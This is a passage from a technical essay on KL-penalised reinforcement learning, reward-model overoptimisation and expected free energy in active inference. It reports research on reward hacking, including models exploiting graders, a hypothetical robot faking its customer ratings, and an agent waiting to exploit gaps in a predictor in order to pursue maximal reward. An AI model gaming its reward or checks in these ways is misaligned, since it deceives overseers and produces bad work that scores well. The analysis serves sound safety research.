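where KL(π‖π₀) is the average of ln[π(x)/π₀(x)] over the replies x that the policy π gives. Like λ, β is the number of units of reward the agent will give up to avoid one nat.

The best policy has a simple formula:

π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, rearrange the formula to get r(x) = β ln[π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

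E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The policy cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of actions.

Suppose a customer asks the delivery robot when a parcel will arrive, and the robot has three possible replies. The people who trained the reward model rated replies before any parcel had arrived, so the model overrates a false promise.

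| Reply | True value | Reward | π₀ | Best policy at β = 2 | At β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some time today" (true) | 1 | 1 | 70% | 56% | 2% |
| "Between three and four" (true) | 2 | 2 | 29% | 38% | 7% |
| "In five minutes" (false) | 0 | 5 | 1% | 6% | 91% |

At β = 2, the three weights are 0.70 × e^0.5 = 1.15, 0.29 × e^1 = 0.79 and 0.01 × e^2.5 = 0.12, and dividing each by their sum gives the percentages. The average true value is 1.28 under π₀, 1.32 at β = 2 and 0.15 at β = 0.5. With the large penalty (β = 2), the robot learns to be more precise but makes a few more false promises, while with the small one (β = 0.5) it makes mostly false promises.

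*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of training as tilting the reference policy π₀ towards high-reward responses. Tilting multiplies probabilities, so a response that has zero probability under π₀ can never appear, however high its reward.

The penalty equals the average surprisal of the robot's replies under π₀ minus the entropy of the robot's own policy. The entropy term makes the best policy a mixture. If the penalty were surprisal alone, the robot would always give the vague reply at β = 2 and always give the false promise at β = 0.5.

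### Where the objective comes from

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived this objective from the resources that decisions require. An antelope that compared every escape route before running would be eaten before it finished. In their theory, a decision-maker starts from habitual choice probabilities π₀ and uses resources to change them to π. They assume that the resources needed to narrow down the possibilities depend only on probability, add up over successive steps and are greater for less likely events. Only a multiple of −ln p, where p is the event's probability, meets all these conditions, so the average resources needed to move from π₀ to π are a multiple of the KL divergence.

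Their β is the inverse of the β used here, so a large positive value describes a decision-maker with ample resources, who almost always picks the best option. At zero, the decision-maker follows habit. At large negative values, the formula gives the worst option, which they use to describe a pessimist's expectations about the environment.

The theory penalises computation and does not address safety. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), the penalty came to language models through control theory, and a 2017 paper by Natasha Jaques and colleagues first applied it to sequence models, to preserve what the models had learned from data before reward training.

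Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat π₀ as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as evidence, so that π* is the result of updating one on the other. The link to free energy is direct. Dividing the objective by −β gives

Σ π(x) ln[π(x)/(π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β))]

which has the form of variational free energy, with the policy in place of the belief.

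Korbak and colleagues' case for the penalty applies even when the reward is perfect. A pure maximiser would produce only the highest-scoring text, and they argue that nobody wants a language model that can write only one thing. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training, although they accept that the objective can be described as maximising a modified reward. Reading the objective as Bayesian inference doesn't correct a flawed reward either. At β = 0.5, the robot makes false promises 91% of the time because it has updated correctly on bad evidence.

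### Unusual behaviour and surprising observations

This term penalises unusual behaviour but not surprising observations. If π₀ predicts human couriers, and couriers cross the busy market every day, the robot can cross it too without penalty, despite the 6 nats of surprise there. Sitting in the closed room would be penalised heavily because couriers hardly ever do that, even though nothing in the room is surprising. The difference is easy to miss in a chatbot, because the words it writes are both its actions and the kind of text it learned to predict, but a bizarre question from a user adds nothing to the penalty.

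InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used a second prediction term as well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a version called PPO-ptx, which adds to the objective

γ·E[ln π(x)], averaged over pretraining text x

where γ is a weight. This rewards the model for predicting text that other people wrote, while the KL penalty applies to text that the model itself writes. The extra term therefore works like L_pred in the previous section. It helps the model keep its general skills, but does not directly constrain its replies. A robot could go on predicting couriers' logs perfectly while promising every customer a parcel in five minutes.

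People preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, a PPO-ptx model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The version without the pretraining mix also did significantly better than GPT-3, so the mix does not explain the preference.

### How far the policy can move before quality falls

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of replies to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then trained language models against the proxies. As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

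With d = √KL as the distance from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and the proxy picks one, it followed R = d(a − bd). Gao and colleagues chose the second formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

The formulas also show how far the KL can go past the peak before the gain in gold score is lost. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. In reinforcement learning, the gain is lost at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

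Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

All these reinforcement learning runs used β = 0. When Gao and colleagues added the penalty, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalised policy reached a higher proxy score at a given distance, but no higher gold score, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

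A more recent test supports this finding. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against an AI judge at five penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking, meaning high scores for bad work, at every weight. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the problem also occurs in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and that Gao and colleagues' formula fits these methods too.

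How far it is worth moving depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true values of replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats, no policy can improve on the reference by more than

σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The K part comes from an inequality that holds for every t > 0: the improvement is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ makes this bound as small as possible and gives σ√(2K). So 2 nats can buy at most 2 standard deviations of improvement, and 8 nats at most 4.

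The data part grows slowly, so when M is large, ten times as many comparisons raise the useful limit by only 2.3 nats. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the true score. The bound shows where improvement must stop, but not how quickly quality falls after that.

### When rare, extreme rewards defeat the penalty

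The limit of σ√(2K) depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that there is no such limit when extreme rewards are more common. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

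e^(tx)·P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

Suppose the proxy rewards of the reference policy's replies are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean. Then, by the theorem, for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy beats the target while staying within the limit. If the true value is light-tailed, a small enough KL leaves it almost unchanged, so a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its replies are almost no better than before.

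A policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the predictor by very occasionally producing an extremely high reward. Suppose the predictor's chance of a reward above x is 1/x². Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million replies and average 2,000. A policy that produces them in 1% of its replies raises its average reward by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the predictor. Rewards above a million occur once in a trillion replies and average two million. Producing them once in 100,000 replies also adds about 20 to the average reward, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. If the chance of exceeding x were e^(−x), which is light-tailed, both policies would diverge by about 10 nats, so aiming for more extreme rewards would not reduce the divergence.

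Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering β towards zero raises the true value without limit if V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution.

The paper then tested two real reward models on 30,000 random texts and 16,000 replies from a chatbot. The scores looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. The paper also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A chatbot that used the best of these 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from its starting point and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The disaster the theorem describes therefore seems unlikely with these two models, and designers can rule it out by capping the reward.

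However, the reassuring result assumes that the error is independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate this assumption. In the example of the robot's three replies, rewards never exceed 5, so there is no heavy tail. But the error falls entirely on the worst reply, so a small β still ruins the policy.

### What designers do now

Many developers have dropped the penalty when training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it because such models have to move a long way from their starting point and because a rule that checks the final answer replaces the reward model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 50 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 47 for DeepSeek's model from the same base, and took half as many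 training steps. The gain doesn't show that removing the penalty helped, because DAPO made several other changes and did not test the removal separately.

*UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO in removing the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept it but varied its strength by subject, reporting that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. DeepSeek also corrected its estimate of the KL divergence. The old estimate could give enormous weight to words that the trained model had made much less likely than the reference did, which destabilised training.

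Dropping the penalty for moving away from the original model can harm performance later in training. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles images and text improved faster at visual mathematics without the penalty, but its performance eventually declined, while the penalised model kept improving. The penalised model also did better on general benchmarks throughout. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the original model predicted how much a model forgot, whether it trained on rewards or on examples.

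*Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and attributed the low forgetting of reinforcement learning mainly to the model learning from its own outputs, rather than to the KL penalty. A model trained this way may stay fairly close to its starting point even without the penalty, which would explain why many designers can omit it.

A reward can be flawed even when answers are checked by rule. In the coding tasks of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without any penalty learned to exploit the grader in 49.8% of cases. A stronger KL penalty suppressed this, but it also kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's, so most of the benefit of training was lost.

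Another weakness is that when a grader accepts both honest solutions and cheats, the penalty preserves their original ratio among the accepted answers. This follows from the formula for π*, in which two answers with the same reward have the same exp(r/β) and so keep the relative odds they had in π₀. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) demonstrates this in a case where training without a penalty would have made cheating rarer. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

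*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the KL penalty controls how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. Its method instead suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable, and it reached a higher true score than any KL weight in the comparison. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaces the reference policy π₀ with the current policy, which worked better than a fixed β or one that shrinks during training. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses the reference policy to calibrate the reward, which reduced reward hacking even with β = 0.

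The penalty limits the damage, mostly by limiting how much the agent learns from the reward. This is worthwhile when the reward is poor and the reference is already acceptable. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge", because the policy still maximises the same flawed reward over a smaller set of options.

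### Is matching a distribution safer than maximising a score?

Some supporters of the free energy principle suggest replacing the reward with a distribution of acceptable actions and outcomes, because a maximiser told to end world hunger might do so by killing everyone. Designers would first record how people make decisions in some area and train an agent to reproduce their mixture of actions and outcomes. They would then shift the target outcomes slightly towards better ones, keep the distribution of actions the same, retrain the agent and repeat. Some targets would be unreachable, but small steps would help them find reachable ones.

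In the discussion of SMiRL, Berseth and colleagues suggest that future work might use surprise minimisation to soften the effects of a badly specified reward, since unusual behaviour probably departs from what the designer intended. They did not test this.

Matching a target distribution gives an agent a reason to stop at the target only if the objective penalises overshooting it. Millidge separates evidence objectives, which favour outcomes that the target makes probable, from divergence objectives, which penalise any mismatch between the agent's distribution and the target. Suppose couriers deliver 95% of parcels on time, and a delivery robot takes this figure as its target. Average surprisal under the target is an evidence objective. It is 0.05 nats for a robot that is always on time and 0.20 nats for one that is on time 95% of the time, so minimising it pushes the robot towards 100%.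 Under a divergence objective, the always-punctual robot has a penalty of 0.05 nats and the 95% robot has none, so the robot has no reason to jump red lights to reach 100%.

Matching a distribution and maximising a KL-penalised reward are closely related. The reward maximiser already matches a distribution, π*, and a designer can make it match any target p that π₀ can produce by setting the reward to β ln(p/π₀). The safety of the result therefore depends on whether the target is good. Recorded human behaviour may well be a better source for the target than a reward model, but it has its own problems.

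#### The reference can be wrong

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that tying an image generator too closely to a weak reference can pull it towards low-quality images. An overconfident reference can also cause problems. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), shrinking the variance of a reference policy made training unstable or stopped it from working, even though the policy's average actions stayed the same.

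A more worrying problem is that when the reference is a predictor of people the designers trust, an agent can stay close to the predictor without staying close to the people (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*). Suppose human couriers never drive down the canal steps, but the predictor can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.5%. A robot that takes the steps 0.5% of the time matches the predictor exactly, yet its KL divergence from the couriers is infinite.

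Cohen and colleagues prove that more data need not fix this for an idealised Bayesian predictor. For each hypothesis about how people behave, another makes the same predictions until an unprecedented event, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Past data can't distinguish the two, and the second takes only a slightly longer program to describe, so the predictor assigns it meaningful probability. An agent can wait for such an event and then pursue nearly maximal reward while keeping the total KL small. A safe limit on KL can therefore grow only extremely slowly as data accumulates.

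Present systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. When Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model under a KL penalty, it exploited the predictor's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose a predictor that asks for human help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet compute it at a useful scale.

#### Good actions can be rare too

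Suppose the robot discovers an excellent new route that couriers would take once in a thousand trips. If it always takes that route, it diverges from the predictor by 6.9 nats, exactly as much as if it always did something terrible that is equally rare. The protection against terrible actions is also not very strong, because a limit of 1 nat lets a one-in-a-million action become as common as about one in ten. A limit tight enough to prevent disasters also prevents most inventions.

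Imitating inventors would not easily solve this. Much of their work is thinking, which leaves no visible record, and no record contains the outcome that matters.

#### Control makes outcomes easier to match

The proposal to improve outcomes while keeping actions the same also has a flaw. If the robot must choose actions with the same probabilities as a courier in every situation, it can't achieve better outcomes than the courier in the same world. Outcomes can improve only if the designers fix how often the robot takes each action on average and let it decide when. The robot could then make as many phone calls and left turns as a courier does, but use them for something no courier would do.

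Some ways of meeting the target are more reliable than others. Suppose the target is for customers to rate 90% of deliveries as good. The robot could deliver parcels well, but customers' moods and traffic would make its ratings vary. It would match the target more exactly by choosing easy customers or entering the ratings itself. SMiRL's robot also makes outcomes more predictable, but harmlessly, by building a shelter against changeable weather. Entering ratings may not count as a departure from human behaviour if the couriers' logs used as the reference contain no case in which a courier could have done it.

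## How does active inference turn reward into a prediction?

An active inference agent also works from a target distribution. With the right target, a reward maximiser and a surprise minimiser are the same agent. Write u(o) for the reward that a designer attaches to outcome o, and define

p(o) = exp(u(o)/τ)/Z

Here τ is a positive number, and Z is the sum of exp(u(o)/τ) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

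−ln p(o) = ln Z − u(o)/τ

Z and τ are the same for every outcome, so the policy with the highest expected reward also has the lowest expected surprisal under p.

Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of 2 for delivering a parcel on time, 1 for delivering it late and 0 for losing it.

| Outcome | Reward | p at τ = 1 | Surprisal | p at τ = 0.5 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 2 | 66.5% | 0.41 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
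| Late | 1 | 24.5% | 1.41 | 11.7% | 2.14 |
| Lost | 0 | 9.0% | 2.41 | 1.6% | 4.14 |

On a fast road, the robot delivers 80% of parcels on time and loses the rest, for an average reward of 1.6 units. On a careful road, it delivers half on time and half late, for an average of 1.5. At τ = 1, the expected surprisal is 0.81 nats for the fast road and 0.91 for the careful one. At τ = 0.5, the figures are 0.94 and 1.14. The fast road has the lower expected surprisal in both cases, but halving τ doubles the gap because each extra unit of reward reduces surprisal by 1/τ nats. Changing τ doesn't affect which road is preferred while surprisal under p is the whole objective. If the objective has another term, τ determines how much reward counts relative to that term.

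johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, proves the same equivalence in terms of data compression. The most efficient code for a model gives short descriptions to the states that the model makes probable, so the length of a description is a surprisal. A builder who turns a pile of lumber into a house shortens the description of the world, in a code meant for worlds that contain houses. Every model corresponds to a utility function in this way. Every utility function corresponds to a whole family of models, one for each value of τ, because multiplying all utilities by a positive constant changes no choices.

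The construction works only if Z is finite, which it always is for a finite list of outcomes. But if the robot earned 1 unit per parcel with no limit on the number of parcels, the sum would grow without bound and no such distribution would exist.

p is a preference distribution, so it stays fixed whatever the robot experiences. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* describes p as a "wrong" model that the optimiser uses on purpose. The robot therefore needs a second distribution, q, for what it actually expects to happen.

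Expected surprisal under p then splits into two parts:

−Σ q(o) ln p(o) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of what the robot expects, and the KL divergence measures how far its expectations are from its preferences. The entropy and divergence are 0.50 and 0.31 nats for the fast road, and 0.69 and 0.21 nats for the careful road. A robot that minimised only the divergence would take the careful road and earn less reward. The post describes a way to make minimising divergence agree with maximising reward. The robot's record of the day also includes what would have happened on the road it did not take, and p gives every possible value of that entry the same probability. The record is then equally random whichever road the robot takes, so the road with the smaller divergence also has the larger reward.

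### Expected free energy

Planning is harder when outcomes depend on something the robot cannot see. Suppose a customer is equally likely to be at home or out, and call this hidden state s. For a given action, let q(s) be the robot's belief about s before it sees the outcome o, q(o|s) its forecast of o in each state, and q(s|o) the belief it would hold after seeing o.

Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation that the agent has already made. To score a future action, active inference averages over the observations that the agent predicts. It also replaces the agent's model with a biased one, p(o)q(s|o), in which preferred outcomes are likely. The result is the expected free energy:

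G = E[ln q(s) − ln p(o) − ln q(s|o)]

Putting the two beliefs about s together gives the first of its two common forms:

G = E[−ln p(o)] − E[ln(q(s|o)/q(s))]

The first term is the expected surprisal under the preferences, which equals negative expected reward up to scale and a constant. The second is the information gain, the average KL divergence between the belief after the observation and the belief before it. A low G therefore means that preferred outcomes, useful information or both are expected.

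By Bayes' rule, q(s|o)/q(s) equals q(o|s)/q(o). Substituting this and regrouping gives the other form:

G = KL(q(o)‖p(o)) + E[H(q(o|s))]

The divergence, called the risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. The other term, called the ambiguity, measures how uncertain the robot would still be about the outcome if it knew the hidden state.

Suppose the robot can either ring the customer's bell or try a neighbour. If it rings the bell, the delivery succeeds if the customer is at home and fails otherwise. The neighbour accepts 80% of parcels whether or not the customer is at home. A success is worth 1.39 units more than a failure, so at τ = 1 the preference distribution is 80% success and 20% failure.

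| Action | Surprisal under p | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring the bell | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Try the neighbour | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ringing the bell has the lower G, even though it succeeds only half the time, because either result tells the robot whether the customer is at home. The risk and ambiguity columns give the same totals. The neighbour option matches the preferences exactly, but the neighbour's answer stays uncertain even if the robot knows where the customer is.

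In the usual formulation, the agent picks a plan at random with probability proportional to exp(−G), so this robot would ring the bell about 57% of the time. Mazzaglia and colleagues also give the agent credit for gaining information about its model's parameters. If the robot did not know how often the neighbour accepts parcels, trying the neighbour would earn some credit too.

### The weight is in the preferences

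G has no λ in it, but it does have a weight. Multiplying it by −τ and substituting the definition of p gives

−τG = E[u(o)] + τ × (information gain) − τ ln Z

The last term is the same for every action, so the agent maximises expected reward plus a bonus of τ units of reward for each nat of information. By ringing the bell, the robot gains 0.69 nats but gives up 0.3 × 1.39 = 0.42 units of reward, so ringing is better only if τ is above 0.6. At τ = 0.5, the preference distribution assigns 94% probability to success, and G is 0.75 for the bell and 0.62 for the neighbour, so the robot tries the neighbour.

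This objective differs from reward minus λ times world-model error, whether λ is positive or negative. Suppose one screen shows one of four pictures at random and another always shows the same picture. The robot knows how both work and likes all four pictures equally. With an error penalty it avoids the random screen, which has 1.39 nats of surprisal at every look, and with an error bonus it seeks that screen out. An active inference robot is indifferent, because surprisal under its preferences is 1.39 nats at both screens and it has nothing to learn at either. The ambiguity term is 1.39 nats higher at the random screen, as an error penalty would be, but the risk term is lower there by the same amount.

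A designer therefore sets the balance between reward and curiosity through the sharpness of the preferences, and must also choose their shape. Torresan and colleagues tested several options on a grid of nine squares. Their agents had to get from one corner to the opposite one, without knowing at first what their moves did. Of the 256 possible four-move plans, six reach the goal. Hard preferences put nearly all the probability on one square, while soft preferences spread it out and favoured squares closer to the goal. Some agents of each kind also had goal shaping, in which separate preference distributions for each time step mark out a route.

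Ten agents of each kind trained for 200 episodes. With hard preferences and shaping, all ten reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft preferences and shaping, they took longer and still failed occasionally later on. Without shaping, both kinds learned more slowly, and their success rate collapsed briefly around episode 50. The agents with soft preferences spent 15% of their time at the goal, and those with hard preferences spent 14.2%. The maximum possible is 20%, because the goal is four moves away in a five-step episode.

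We can't conclude much about sharpness from the difference between 15% and 14.2%, especially with ten agents on each side. The comparison also changes more than τ. If a hard preference gives every wrong square a probability of 0.001, a square next to the goal has 6.9 nats of surprisal, the same as the starting square. Soft preferences show the agent which squares are closer. Shaping helps it even more, because the designer has to solve the maze before writing the preferences. With this help, the shaped agents learned less about how their moves worked. Agents without shaping eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues think this might help the agents if something blocked one of the routes, but did not test it.

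### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

Reinforcement learning researchers usually add a curiosity bonus by hand. Supporters of active inference see it as an advantage that their theory already includes one. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston and colleagues call expected free energy, G, "a fairly universal objective function", since its terms also appear in optimal experimental design and several theories of control. The usual argument for G starts from the principle that an agent minimises free energy in everything it does. Such an agent must expect to choose plans that minimise its future free energy, which G is supposed to be.

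Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute the last step. They define a rival quantity, the free energy of the future (FEF), by taking ordinary free energy and averaging it over predicted observations. If p(o,s) is the biased model, the two formulas are

FEF = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p(o,s)]

G = E[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

Ordinary free energy scores the belief that the agent holds after an observation, and so does FEF, whereas G has the belief from before it. The difference between the two formulas is exactly the information gain:

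G = FEF − information gain

So the curiosity in G appears because someone subtracted an information term, and extending free energy into the future does not produce it.

Millidge and colleagues also point out that FEF is an upper bound on expected surprisal under the preferences, just as ordinary free energy is an upper bound on surprisal. When the agent's beliefs are accurate, G is instead a lower bound on this expected surprisal, so a low G does not guarantee that expected surprisal is low. For example, the bell has the lower G of the two actions (0.22 against 0.50) but the higher expected surprisal (0.92 against 0.50).

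They also conclude that an agent that minimises FEF would actively avoid information, but that seems to depend on how the designer writes the biased model. If it is a biased forecast p(o|s) multiplied by the agent's belief q(s), then FEF equals E[−ln p(o|s)] plus the information gain, so it does penalise learning. If it is p(o)q(s|o), the version that leads to G, the two beliefs in FEF cancel and leave only the surprisal under the preferences. The agent is then indifferent to information, like a reward maximiser that looks one step ahead. Neither version rewards information, so their main point holds in both cases. They suspect that a proper account of exploration must model how information gathered now helps the agent get reward later.

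Their own proposal is the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), the divergence between the future that the agent predicts and the one it wants:

FEEF = KL(q(o,s)‖p(o,s))

This quantity gives the same credit for information gain as G. It also becomes ordinary free energy once the observation is known, so one formula can serve both perception and planning. Millidge and colleagues recommend it as a "plug-in replacement" for G. However, it equals G minus the ambiguity, leaving only the risk, so replacing G with it can change what the agent does.

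| Objective | Ring the bell | Try the neighbour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEF, with p(o)q(s\|o) as the biased model | 0.92 | 0.50 | Neighbour |
| Expected free energy, G | 0.22 | 0.50 | Bell |
| FEEF | 0.22 | 0 | Neighbour |

The FEEF robot tries the neighbour because doing so succeeds 80% of the time, exactly the rate its preference distribution specifies. Like the robot that had to match the couriers' 95% punctuality, it has no reason to do better than its target. A designer who switches from G to FEEF would have to choose the preferences again.

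Millidge and colleagues do not argue against using G in practice. They leave open which formula the free energy principle requires, if it requires any, and they note that their analysis covers only discrete time steps, whereas the original theory was about continuous time.

### Do the competing formulas agree?

The literature on active inference has at least four formulas for expected free energy and often treats them as interchangeable. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the expected free energy*, tried to derive all four from one definition. They keep the agent's forecast and its target strictly apart, because older papers use the same symbol for both. Two of the formulas are the forms of G above, with preferences over outcomes. The other two put the preferences on hidden states. One of these is risk over states plus ambiguity:

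KL(q(s)‖p(s)) + E[H(q(o|s))]

The other formula rearranges the same quantity into an energy and an entropy. Champion and colleagues prove that the two outcome formulas are equal, that the two state formulas are equal, and that the outcome formulas never give a higher value than the state formulas. The last result assumes that the target and the forecast link states to outcomes in the same way.

This assumption rules out some preferences. In the paper's example, an observation has a probability of 0.6 in one state and 0.4 in the other, like a sensor light that is green 60% of the time when a gate is open and 40% when it is shut. However often the gate is open, the light will be green between 40% and 60% of the time. A designer who wants it green 80% of the time would need the gate to be open with a probability of 2 and shut with a probability of −1, which is impossible. So some preferences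 over outcomes don't correspond to any preference over states. Every preference over outcomes corresponds to one only if each state produces its own distinct outcome.

Champion and colleagues point out that working agents can avoid the problem by using only one kind of preference. Preferences over states are always valid, but they are hard to specify when the agent's neural network learns its own states, because nobody knows what those states mean.

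They leave open whether defining preferences over outcomes or over states affects behaviour. The two-screen example shows that it can. If the designer wants the robot at the random screen with probability 90% and at the still one with probability 10%, the matching preferences over pictures are 32.5% for the picture on the still screen and 22.5% for each of the other three.

| Formula | Random screen | Still screen |
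|---|---|---|
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | 1.49 | 2.30 |
| Risk over outcomes plus ambiguity | 1.40 | 1.12 |

The robot with preferences over states goes to the random screen, as the designer wanted. The robot with preferences over outcomes goes to the still screen, because that screen always shows the picture with the highest preferred probability. This example shows that the two formulas can rank actions in opposite orders, although according to the paper, minimising the state formula also minimises the outcome formula because the state formula is an upper bound.

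Both definitions have drawbacks. The state formula can be derived from the assumption that the agent will end up in its preferred states, but the outcome formulas do not follow from it. Champion and colleagues can recover the other three formulas from the outcome formula, though they get a bound rather than an equality for the state formulas. Nobody has derived the outcome formula itself from first principles. Friston and colleagues instead start from the physics of systems with almost no random fluctuation, in which outcomes reveal states, ambiguity is negligible and all four formulas coincide. They keep the ambiguity term in applications so that agents will look for unambiguous situations. Champion and colleagues reply that this leaves open the general case, in which observations are uncertain.

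They also prove that a target and a forecast that share both q(o|s) and q(s|o) must be identical. By Bayes' rule, the target's probabilities for the states are proportional to the forecast's, and since both add up to 1, they must be equal. The robot would then want exactly what it already expected. A designer who uses the biased model p(o)q(s|o), which takes q(s|o) from the forecast, therefore cannot also assume that the target has the ordinary q(o|s), though some older papers did.

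### Planning as ordinary inference

Two papers from 2026 try to derive planning with G from ordinary free energy. The first changes the agent's model and keeps the free energy formula as it is, while the second also adds a correction to the formula. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, multiply the agent's predictive model by its preference distribution and by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors. These raise the probability of

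- plans that keep many future states possible
- states in which observations are predictable
- observations that would teach the agent about unknown parameters.

They prove that the variational free energy of the enlarged model is

F = E[G] + complexity + constant

where E averages over the plans that the agent is considering. Complexity is the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about the future and its predictive model. The proof assumes that once the states are given, the agent's beliefs about observations and parameters no longer depend on the plan. It also uses preferences over states, so the G in it is a state formula.

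This gives supporters of the free energy principle the single objective they wanted, but it doesn't refute Millidge and colleagues. The paper states that the three factors were constructed to produce G. They also contain the agent's own beliefs, so they change while it plans, which is unusual for priors. Curiosity still comes from the designer, but the proof shows that the designer can put it into the model and then use standard inference methods. This matters in practice because earlier planners often had to score every possible plan.

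The experiments also exposed a weakness in how agents normally use G. The usual method scores fixed sequences of actions, so it cannot represent a plan such as "look at the sign, then go where it points". In a maze with random transitions and a cue that revealed the goal, agents using the usual method visited the cue in 66% of 200 episodes and reached the goal in 61%. Agents using the new method, which plans an action for each state that might arise, did both in every episode.

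*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) argues that the enlarged model is still not enough for proper planning, because inference about a preferred future tends to assume good luck. Suppose the robot's route crosses a drawbridge that is up half the time. If the robot reasons from the premise that the parcel arrived on time, it will conclude that the bridge was down and may plan as if it will be. In 2024, Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed correcting this by adding the entropy of the policy to the free energy. With that correction and p ∝ exp(u), the objective becomes exactly expected reward, a result that belongs to the wider study of control as inference.

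The new theorem rewrites the three epistemic priors as entropies too. For each time step, with θ for the unknown parameters, they add

2H(o|s,θ) − H(o|s) − H(next state | state, action)

The first two terms equal H(o|s,θ) minus [H(o|s) − H(o|s,θ)], which is the ambiguity minus the information gained about θ. The last term favours plans that leave the next state uncertain. The identity is exact and separates the formula into parts that the researchers could switch off one at a time. They conclude that full planning with expected free energy requires both the 2024 correction and these entropies.

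Their experiments show why ambiguity and information gain have to be separate terms. In a game called Frozen Lake, one action permanently sharpens the agent's sensors, which reduces later ambiguity. An older method that gives no credit for information about θ succeeded in 95.6% of 1,000 episodes, and the full method succeeded in 95.9%. In RockSample, the agent can spend a time step on one noisy reading of whether a rock is valuable. The reading leaves later ambiguity unchanged and is useful only for what it reveals. The full method checked the rocks and averaged 4.01 units of reward. All the other methods, including the older one, went straight to the exit and earned 1 unit.

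These worlds are small and have a finite number of states. The agent also has to hold its belief about θ fixed while it plans, and it updates that belief only from real observations. The entropies have opposing effects, so nobody has proved that the algorithm converges. The researchers tuned a damping factor by hand for each game.

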